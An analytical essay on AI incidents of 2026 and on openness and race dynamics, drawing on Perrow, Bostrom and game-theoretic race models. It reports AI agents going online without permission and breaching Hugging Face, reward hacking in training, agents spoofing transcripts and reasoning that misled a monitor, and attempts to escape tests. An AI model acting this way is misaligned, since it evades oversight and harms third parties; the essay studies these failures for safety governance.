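| Hugging Face breach | AI systems often cheat for rewards; OpenAI staff had seen agents online without permission in late May | Computing power and staff time to extend existing monitors to evaluations | OpenAI requires monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
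| Anthropic's open tests | Earlier models had sometimes acted recklessly to finish a task | A check of the connection before each test, and live monitoring | Anthropic asks test partners to verify isolation, confirm that each task is solvable and state its limits; new software blocks attempts to leave a test |
| Medicare delay | By mid-August at the latest, OpenAI knew what its agent had done | A short message, and perhaps a later correction | OpenAI promised on 16 September to report and investigate cases of misalignment |
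| Flawed training tasks | Reward hacking was well known, and Anthropic had detected it late in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month's freeze at Anthropic, plus continuing review | Anthropic rebuilt its review process; OpenAI is expanding rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken |

Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported OpenAI's promise of 16 September, which came six days after the company had finally written to Australia.

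### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those volunteers rated the outcome they had heard as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

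The alert of 27 June, for example, now looks like a plain warning, but the staff on call had to judge it without knowing what would follow. Suppose a security tool raises 100 alerts a week and 99 are harmless. Staff who stopped the evaluation every time would make 99 needless stops for each useful one. Nobody can fairly call the decision to continue an obvious mistake without knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. The same is true of some of the warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed.

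OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring would have achieved also benefits from hindsight. The company says its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the estimate is for the monitors in use in late August, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident during its investigation. The monitors it had in June might have done worse.

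Other verdicts are better supported because they do not depend on reading an ambiguous signal correctly. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the internet connection before every test, whether or not anyone suspected a fault. OpenAI could have routinely monitored every evaluation of a model with strong hacking abilities. It already knew about the intrusion when it delayed telling Australia.

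### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection to the idea of an avoidable error in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that, however careful people are, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. The first is a kind of complexity in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning so little slack between steps that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. He also warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

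A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, was more hopeful. From the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. In these high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, staff reported small errors and near misses, practised for emergencies, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it. On one carrier, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The officers diverted aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and publicly praised the seaman the next day.

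The evidence for these habits is limited because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Careless organisations might have some of the same habits, and some of the good records might be due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. But that theory applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and some of the incidents of 2026 did not involve such systems.

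The Hugging Face breach partly fits Perrow's theory. The agents combined separate flaws, passed discoveries to one another and influenced one another's goals, and OpenAI had not planned for any of this. Once the agents were out, they moved faster than the staff. Perrow would have expected an accident like this sooner or later. But the first signs appeared in May and the breach came in July, so there were weeks in which the team that saw the message board could have warned the people handling the outage. The research on reliable organisations explains that period better than Perrow's theory does.

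Anthropic's open tests do not fit Perrow's theory well. He distinguished the accidents his theory explains from ordinary failures of a single part, and the main fault here was a connection that each company had failed to check. A high-reliability organisation would have checked before each run that the sandbox was sealed. The Medicare delay fits the theory even less. Nothing forced OpenAI to act within minutes, and a habit of passing on bad news early would have been enough to prevent it.

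The flawed training tasks are a mixed case. A reward for cheating on a programming exercise can change how a model behaves in a cyberattack test months later, the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow described. But training is loosely coupled, because Anthropic could stop, discard three days of work and start again from an earlier version. The main obstacle to more careful work was that Anthropic was making new tasks faster than people could review them. A company that is willing to fall behind can reduce that pressure by making fewer tasks.

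The unauthorised internet access that led OpenAI to pause training on 20 September supports Perrow's warning that a safety device is one more thing that can break. OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Regular drills, which the Berkeley researchers would have recommended, might have exposed the fault.

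AI companies have many near misses to learn from. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and look for the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cybersecurity threats until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025.

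Logging near misses will be harder for AI than it was on an aircraft carrier, because an agent can mislead the people and software examining its records. According to noze, about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's targets as simulated. Companies therefore need to compare what an agent writes about its actions with separate records that it cannot alter.

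## What can be made open, and what each kind of openness does

A company that keeps good records of its near misses must also decide who else may see them, and whether to give outsiders its code, its test results or the model itself. These disclosures have different effects. The fullest account of them is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an earlier version of which Krakovna drew on in 2016. Bostrom considered openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and governance. A developer can be more or less open about each of them.

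He judged each kind of openness by its effect on two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, roughly what people now call alignment. The political problem is how to get whoever controls very powerful AI to use it for the common good. A disclosure can help with one problem and make the other worse.

### Code, science and data

When a developer publishes code or research, other people can use it at almost no extra cost, so existing techniques spread faster. The effect on new research is less clear. Companies invest in research partly to profit from ideas their rivals lack, so a rule that made them share everything could reduce that investment. But sharing saves people from repeating one another's work. Bostrom concluded that a developer that chooses to be more open about basic research probably speeds up progress, while a general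 rule requiring openness could speed it up or slow it down.

Bostrom thought that the effect on competition mattered more. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose a team finishes a very powerful system and then needs six months to build and test the controls for it. A team with a two-year lead can take the six months, but a team with a two-month lead would fall behind any rival that skipped the work. A team whose safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one is also at a disadvantage in a close race. Having more rivals near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. For these reasons, he worried about openness on code and science in the last stages before superintelligence.

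A closer race also makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Musk gave this as one of his reasons for founding OpenAI. But openness can help a small group win if the last obstacle is an idea rather than a shortage of computing power. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the probability of having found a given idea is *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) for a lone researcher and *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) for a team of *n* people. If everyone works in secret and needs to find all *k* ideas, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

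If *p* is 10% and the team has ten members, for example, *q* is about 65%. When success takes three ideas, the team is about 276 times as likely to succeed as one person working alone. If others have already published two of the three, it is only about 6.5 times as likely. Large companies and governments therefore lose much of their advantage over individuals when ideas are published. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power, which large organisations can afford more easily.

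The danger of misuse also grows with the number of groups that have the technology. Bostrom imagined that advanced biology might make a destructive microbe cheap to create and extremely expensive to defend against. With many independent groups, one would probably release it eventually, and getting all of them to agree on limits would be hard. He thought the political effects of a closer race seemed negative on balance for reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin), though he found the lower risk of monopoly attractive.

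One argument for openness is that outsiders who can study a system may make it safer, though they may also make it more capable. Bostrom suggested that safety could gain more, because developers find out quickly when a system performs badly but may not find out that it is unsafe. They can fool themselves more easily about safety than about performance, so they need an outside opinion on it more. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company does, since they don't profit from the product.

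The case for openness may weaken as very advanced AI gets closer. If such AI is still far off, today's research will have spread widely by the time it arrives, even if it isn't published now, so early openness does little harm. A developer could start out open and become secretive later. But if it can do this whenever it likes, it cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and this promise was one of the main reasons to be open.

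Bostrom thought sharing data was much like sharing code and science, except that data may contain private information about people. Many data sets are also useful for only one application, so publishing them does less to speed up AI in general. Krakovna considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper. She suggested publishing the part of an AGI's code that states its objective and withholding the part that pursues it, so that the public could check the objective against its own values. That would work well for a system whose goals somebody had written down. But the models that learned to cheat from flawed training tasks had picked up goals that nobody wrote, so the public would have learned little from their stated objective.

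### Safety techniques, capabilities and goals

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Sharing these techniques gives rivals better controls without giving them a more powerful model. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face breach, for example, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open internet connection.

His proviso matters because safety findings and trade secrets often appear in the same document, as they did in the METR report that Anthropic redacted. A detailed account of a monitor's weakness could also help someone evade the monitor, so a developer may need to withhold the account until it has fixed the weakness.

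Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public see what is coming, and could lead them to spend more on safety when the danger is high. But it might also make a race more reckless, as it does in a simple model Bostrom built with two colleagues. A government that can see how capable a project has become also knows when to take it over. But publishing the code makes a takeover harder, because the work spreads to more places and countries. On balance, Bostrom thought the political effects of giving many people more foresight were probably good.

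He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. It adds little to the speed of research or the danger of misuse, and it helps projects whose aims many people share. If rivals expect to benefit from whatever the winner builds, they have less reason to cut corners to win. He suggested that developers strengthen this expectation by owning shares in one another, doing joint research or pledging to collaborate.

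### Present people and future people

Whether openness about code and science is good overall can depend on how much weight is given to people alive now. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If openness speeds up progress, more people alive now could live long enough to benefit from superintelligence, which might greatly extend their lives.

Someone who cares only about people alive today might even prefer a closer race and accept some extra danger, because competition makes it more likely that the benefits will be shared widely. A person gains far more by going from no share of an immensely rich future to a small share than by going from a small share to a large one.

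Someone who gives future generations equal weight has much less reason to hurry, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. To them, it matters much more that the leading developer is able to pause. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on both views, so planners can support it without first settling how much future people count.

### Releasing a model's weights

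The openness debate now centres on model weights, which Bostrom did not treat as a separate item. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of an open-source model also publishes the training data and code, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). With the weights alone, outsiders may be unable to tell why a model behaves as it does.

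One argument for releasing a model's weights is independence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that people can run an open-weight model on their own computers, keep their data private and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing the concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, argues for open models for the sake of activists under authoritarian governments. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) warns that restrictions could let a government decide who gets access to information.

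Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). An executive quoted by Cybernews said that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it couldn't get access to a capable enough closed model.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that the company permanently loses control over any copy that someone else downloads. While it keeps the weights, it can watch for misuse, repair safeguards and close accounts. People with the weights can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its own tests. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026) that criminals who used closed models risked exposing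 their methods and targets to the company that ran them, a risk they can now avoid by using a capable open model.

According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, created working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The experiment involved two kinds of openness, since the public fixes revealed the flaws and the public weights provided a tool for exploiting them.

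People disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's article replies that a criminal gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Anthropic similarly fears that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while a vaccine would take years to reach people. It does not want to ban open-weight models, and argues that developers should settle such questions by testing models rigorously before release.

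Companies on both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang calls for more open ones, sells the chips that people need to run them. Testing before release is still the better policy, because a developer that tests first can publish later. It would let most weak models circulate freely, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether openness is good in general.

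### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

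Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. These studies used different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend, but every estimate is well under a year.

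An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI, the American government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

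### Guarding the weights without hiding the facts

A developer that keeps its weights private also has to keep them from thieves. RAND, in a 2024 report on the subject, compared weights to crown jewels because a thief would get the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack them and set out five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

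- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for an easy target.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and disloyal staff.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable states.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of those states.

To reach the middle levels, a developer has to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give very few employees access to the weights, and hire outsiders to try to steal them. SL5 requires much more, including isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of anything public. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, though no public evidence confirms this. The attackers RAND considered were human, but since the Hugging Face incident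 developers may also have to guard the weights from their own models.

The need to guard a model's weights does not justify a secret programme, because none of these measures requires a developer to hide what the model can do. A locked server protects the weights just as well after the developer has published the model's test scores. Publishing the scores might attract more thieves, but any state that could threaten a developer at SL5 already knows that the developer's best model is worth stealing. Hiding the model's capabilities leaves the public and most of government unable to prepare.

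Z.ai disclosed GLM-5.3's capabilities before releasing its weights. In August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and tested its safety with selected security partners. Z.ai then released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Defenders had 11 days to prepare for the release, which nobody could reverse.

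The table compares Z.ai with Anthropic. The labels are rough judgements, since neither company is completely open or closed on most items.

| Kind of openness | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Mostly closed for its main models | Partly open: anyone can get software to run the models, but not the full training code |
| Science | Partly open: much on safety and how models work inside, little on making them more capable | Partly open: technical reports on how it designs and trains models |
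| Data | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Weights | Closed | Open for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Safety techniques | Mostly open: detailed accounts of incidents and repairs | Limited: selected partners joined the safety review of GLM-5.3 |
| Capabilities | Partly open: results for released models, much less on internal ones | Partly open: hacking scores for GLM-5.3 before its weights |
| Goals and governance | Mostly open: its safety policy and the principles it wants Claude to follow | Partly open: the accounts it must publish as a listed company |

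Anthropic comes closer than Z.ai to what Bostrom recommended for the last stages of development, because it shares much of its safety work and keeps the technology to itself. Its main shortcoming is that it reveals little about what its internal models can do. Z.ai's claims are easier to check because outsiders can test the model themselves, but this openness also helps others catch up.

### Bostrom's analysis after nine years

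When Bostrom wrote, most leading developers published much of their research and some of their code. He thought they had good reason to continue, because talented researchers wanted to build a reputation. He also suggested that early openness might become a habit or a commitment that developers would find hard to drop. But OpenAI and Meta stayed open only as long as it suited them. OpenAI abandoned its early openness. Meta had published the weights of earlier models, but it kept Muse Spark closed from April 2026 and then released an open version in October to regain ground in the open-weight market, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

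His prediction of a close race has held up better, though openness is only part of the reason. In Epoch AI's index for spring 2026, the best closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159, 157 and 156, and the best open model scored 152, with overlapping margins of error. All three companies kept their weights and most of their methods private, yet none had pulled far ahead. Ideas can leave a closed company when its staff move to a rival, as Bostrom noted, and closed developers may reach similar results by spending similar amounts on computing power. A developer that stops publishing may therefore gain much less time for safety work than he hoped.

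His six-month example now looks realistic. If a leading company stopped for six months, open developers would catch up with its public models in about four months at their recent pace. But they might slow down, because some train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation) and would learn less from a leader that had stopped improving. The leader might also have a better unreleased model. OpenAI's brief pause in autumn 2026 is little evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause.

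Fear of distillation is also one reason the leading American companies don't release even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The paper proposes letting companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly release open models that have passed independent risk tests.

Bostrom also expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. That is true for training a model, but he did not account for the release of weights, which gives other people the result of that computing. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. A government that restricts chip sales can make it harder for a rival to train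 a frontier model, but it can't stop the rival from downloading one whose weights have been released.

Finally, he thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, though he named cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as concerns. That was reasonable when developers mostly shared research and code that took skill to turn into a product. It is harder to defend for the weights of a model that can already carry out much of a cyberattack. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face repel intruders, but other people can use the same weights to break in elsewhere.

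## How knowing a rival's progress changes the risks of a race

Publishing test scores gives away much less than publishing weights, but rivals can still learn from the scores how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that the chance of disaster tends to rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own. The mathematics of the model gives a more mixed answer.

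### The model

The model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) is the highest capability a team can have. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
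- *e* is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival wins safely. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster.

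Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

### When everyone knows the size of the lead

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is therefore just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

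*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win the race. This level is *s* = Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard's expected payoff from staying behind is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, so it would gain nothing. But if the leader chose safety of 0.5, the laggard could win with safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. The leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least 0.5. If the teams are level, both abandon all precautions and disaster is certain.

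With more than two teams, the same formula applies to the gap between the top two. Extra teams make a narrow gap more likely. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

### When teams know less

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and lower safety makes that victory more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

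If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, where *c* is its capability, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses safety of 0.6, and a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. The stronger team can be careful because it is probably ahead, while the weaker team takes more risk.

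The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | Highest capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has to consider that it might win without cutting corners, in which case cutting them would only add danger. But a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, can see that cutting corners may decide the race.

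It is less clear whether private or public information is safer. With public information, the danger comes from two teams being close in skill, and the chance of this falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ, where µ measures how much skill matters. With private information, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if all *n* teams are weak, so its chance falls much faster, in proportion to 1/µ^*n*. Private information is therefore safer when skill matters a great deal, but public information can be safer when skill matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies.

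Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so they can hardly return to that state. The practical choice is between private and public information, and the model does not support secrecy as a general rule in that choice.

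### When the leader might not win

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If one of two countries has a score that is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a country has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

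More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety adds more to the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether countries should know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, a leader that learns its rival is close gains little by reducing safety, and a laggard that learns it is far behind has less reason to compete. They concluded that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy early in a race, but more dangerous near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

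They also considered a race in which the loser builds the technology too, so its carelessness adds to the danger. The risk is higher in this kind of race, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The AI industry is closer to this than to a race with a single winner, since several companies build and use similar models.

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as a case in which ignorance made a race worse. They contrast it with the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the Americans how close the competition was and led them to speed up their own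 programme. These examples are weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose them to illustrate its predictions, and the missile case is as much about a false claim as about secrecy.

Disclosing a large lead may not calm a bitter rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race that unfolds over time, in which countries may use a technology before learning how to make it safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap between the countries lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

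### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once and cannot respond to what others do. The economists Fudenberg and Koh reached a much more favourable view of transparency in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) by letting companies react. In their model, two companies keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each improvement raises a company's profits but also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop, provided that the other does too.

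If each company can see immediately when the other stops, then once one stops the other does too, and neither goes beyond a certain level of danger. If the news is delayed, a company that stops sees its profits shrink while its rival carries on, and the danger continues to grow. With a long enough delay, both companies may race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop.

Faster news about a rival does not always help if companies distrust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each company believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the companies may still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, neither ever stops, because each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If news arrives faster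 still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The numbers are only illustrative, and cooperation is possible at such low trust because disaster is very likely in the example. Still, the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to keep.

A later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the pacing proposals of 2026. In this game, companies can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Companies can keep level with safety research, each knowing that the other will race if it catches them cheating.

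Hidden internal models weaken that threat. If a company can hide its progress for a time *L*, and the agreed pace is a fraction *g* of full speed, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. For example, a company that agreed to work at half speed but secretly works at full speed for six months gains three months' worth of progress. At moderate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the hidden period is short enough. At low levels, companies race however much they disclose, and at high levels, pacing can survive however long the hidden period is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, independent examiners who work inside a developer, could shorten this period.

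Countries may also have selfish reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this case with a contest much like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues used. Each country can either race or observe a moratorium, and the model includes both the leader's advantage and uncertainty about who will win.

### When disclosure lowers the risk

The results of these models differ mainly because the models allow companies different responses to what they learn. News of a close rival is dangerous if a company can respond only by cutting corners, but it may make an agreement possible if the company can also respond by slowing down.

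Disclosure is most likely to lower the risk when the trailing company is far behind and not very hostile, when luck still matters, or when companies have agreed to slow down and need to know whether the others are doing so. It is most likely to raise the risk when bitter rivals with no agreement to limit the race are nearly level and a small advantage would decide it. Even with an agreement, a company that has little trust in its rivals may refuse to stop first unless monitoring is very fast.

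### What the models leave out

Most of these models concern disclosure of capability. Companies could also disclose how careful they are, with very different effects. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the laggard publicly binds itself to complete safety before the leader chooses, the leader can choose complete safety too and still win. The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to zero, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, and the laggard's rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

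A promise by the leader alone is less effective. If the leader bound itself to complete safety, the laggard could win by choosing safety of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would still fall to about 20%, but the leader would lose the race. A leading company therefore has good reason to want binding rules that also cover its rivals.

Without a binding promise, seeing how rivals behave can make people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that once one player in a simulated race acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. Players' positions in the race and earlier events predicted their choices, but their general willingness to take risks did not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a company that cuts safety earns 2.4 in a round against a careful rival, while the rival earns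 0.6. The race experiment is useful evidence that people respond to pressure as the theories predict, though its players had far less to lose than the head of an AI company.

Disclosure also has to be believable. A company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and Khrushchev's boast shows that an unverified claim can mislead a rival. Verification takes time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI. In the model, a leader has time to respond to cheating because the follower must first catch up. In the variations that allowed any time to respond, that time was shorter after two years than at the start.

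The models assume that private information stays private. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that countries can spy on each other or choose to reveal what they have, and note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A leak of technical methods is worse than a leak of test scores because it also narrows the lead. If such a leak cut the lead in the example from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%.

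Racing may also cause secrecy. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would encourage secrecy and make public debate about the dangers harder. Therefore, if secretive races are dangerous, a planner cannot assume that the secrecy caused the danger.

News of a close rival can make a company less careful only if the company still has precautions to give up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an arms race in which everyone cuts alignment work to the minimum. In such a race, the main argument for hiding capabilities would disappear. AI companies do not seem to have reached that point in 2026. They still take precautions that they could drop under fiercer competition, such as OpenAI's autumn pause in training.

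### How narrow the leads are

The available measurements suggest a close race. In Epoch AI's index for spring 2026, the seven-point gap between the best closed and open models corresponded to a delay of about four months. At that rate, the three points separating OpenAI, Google and Anthropic amount to less than two months.

In the 2013 model, a lead of 1 equals the time a developer would save by abandoning all precautions. We need to know that time to use such a figure in the model, but nobody has measured it. If precautions took six months, as in Bostrom's example, a two-month lead would be one-third of the saving. With enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose safety of 0.67, leaving a 33% chance of disaster. If precautions took two years, the same lead would leave an 83% chance. These are not forecasts, but they show that a two-month lead could be reasonably comfortable or almost useless,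 depending on how long the safety work takes.

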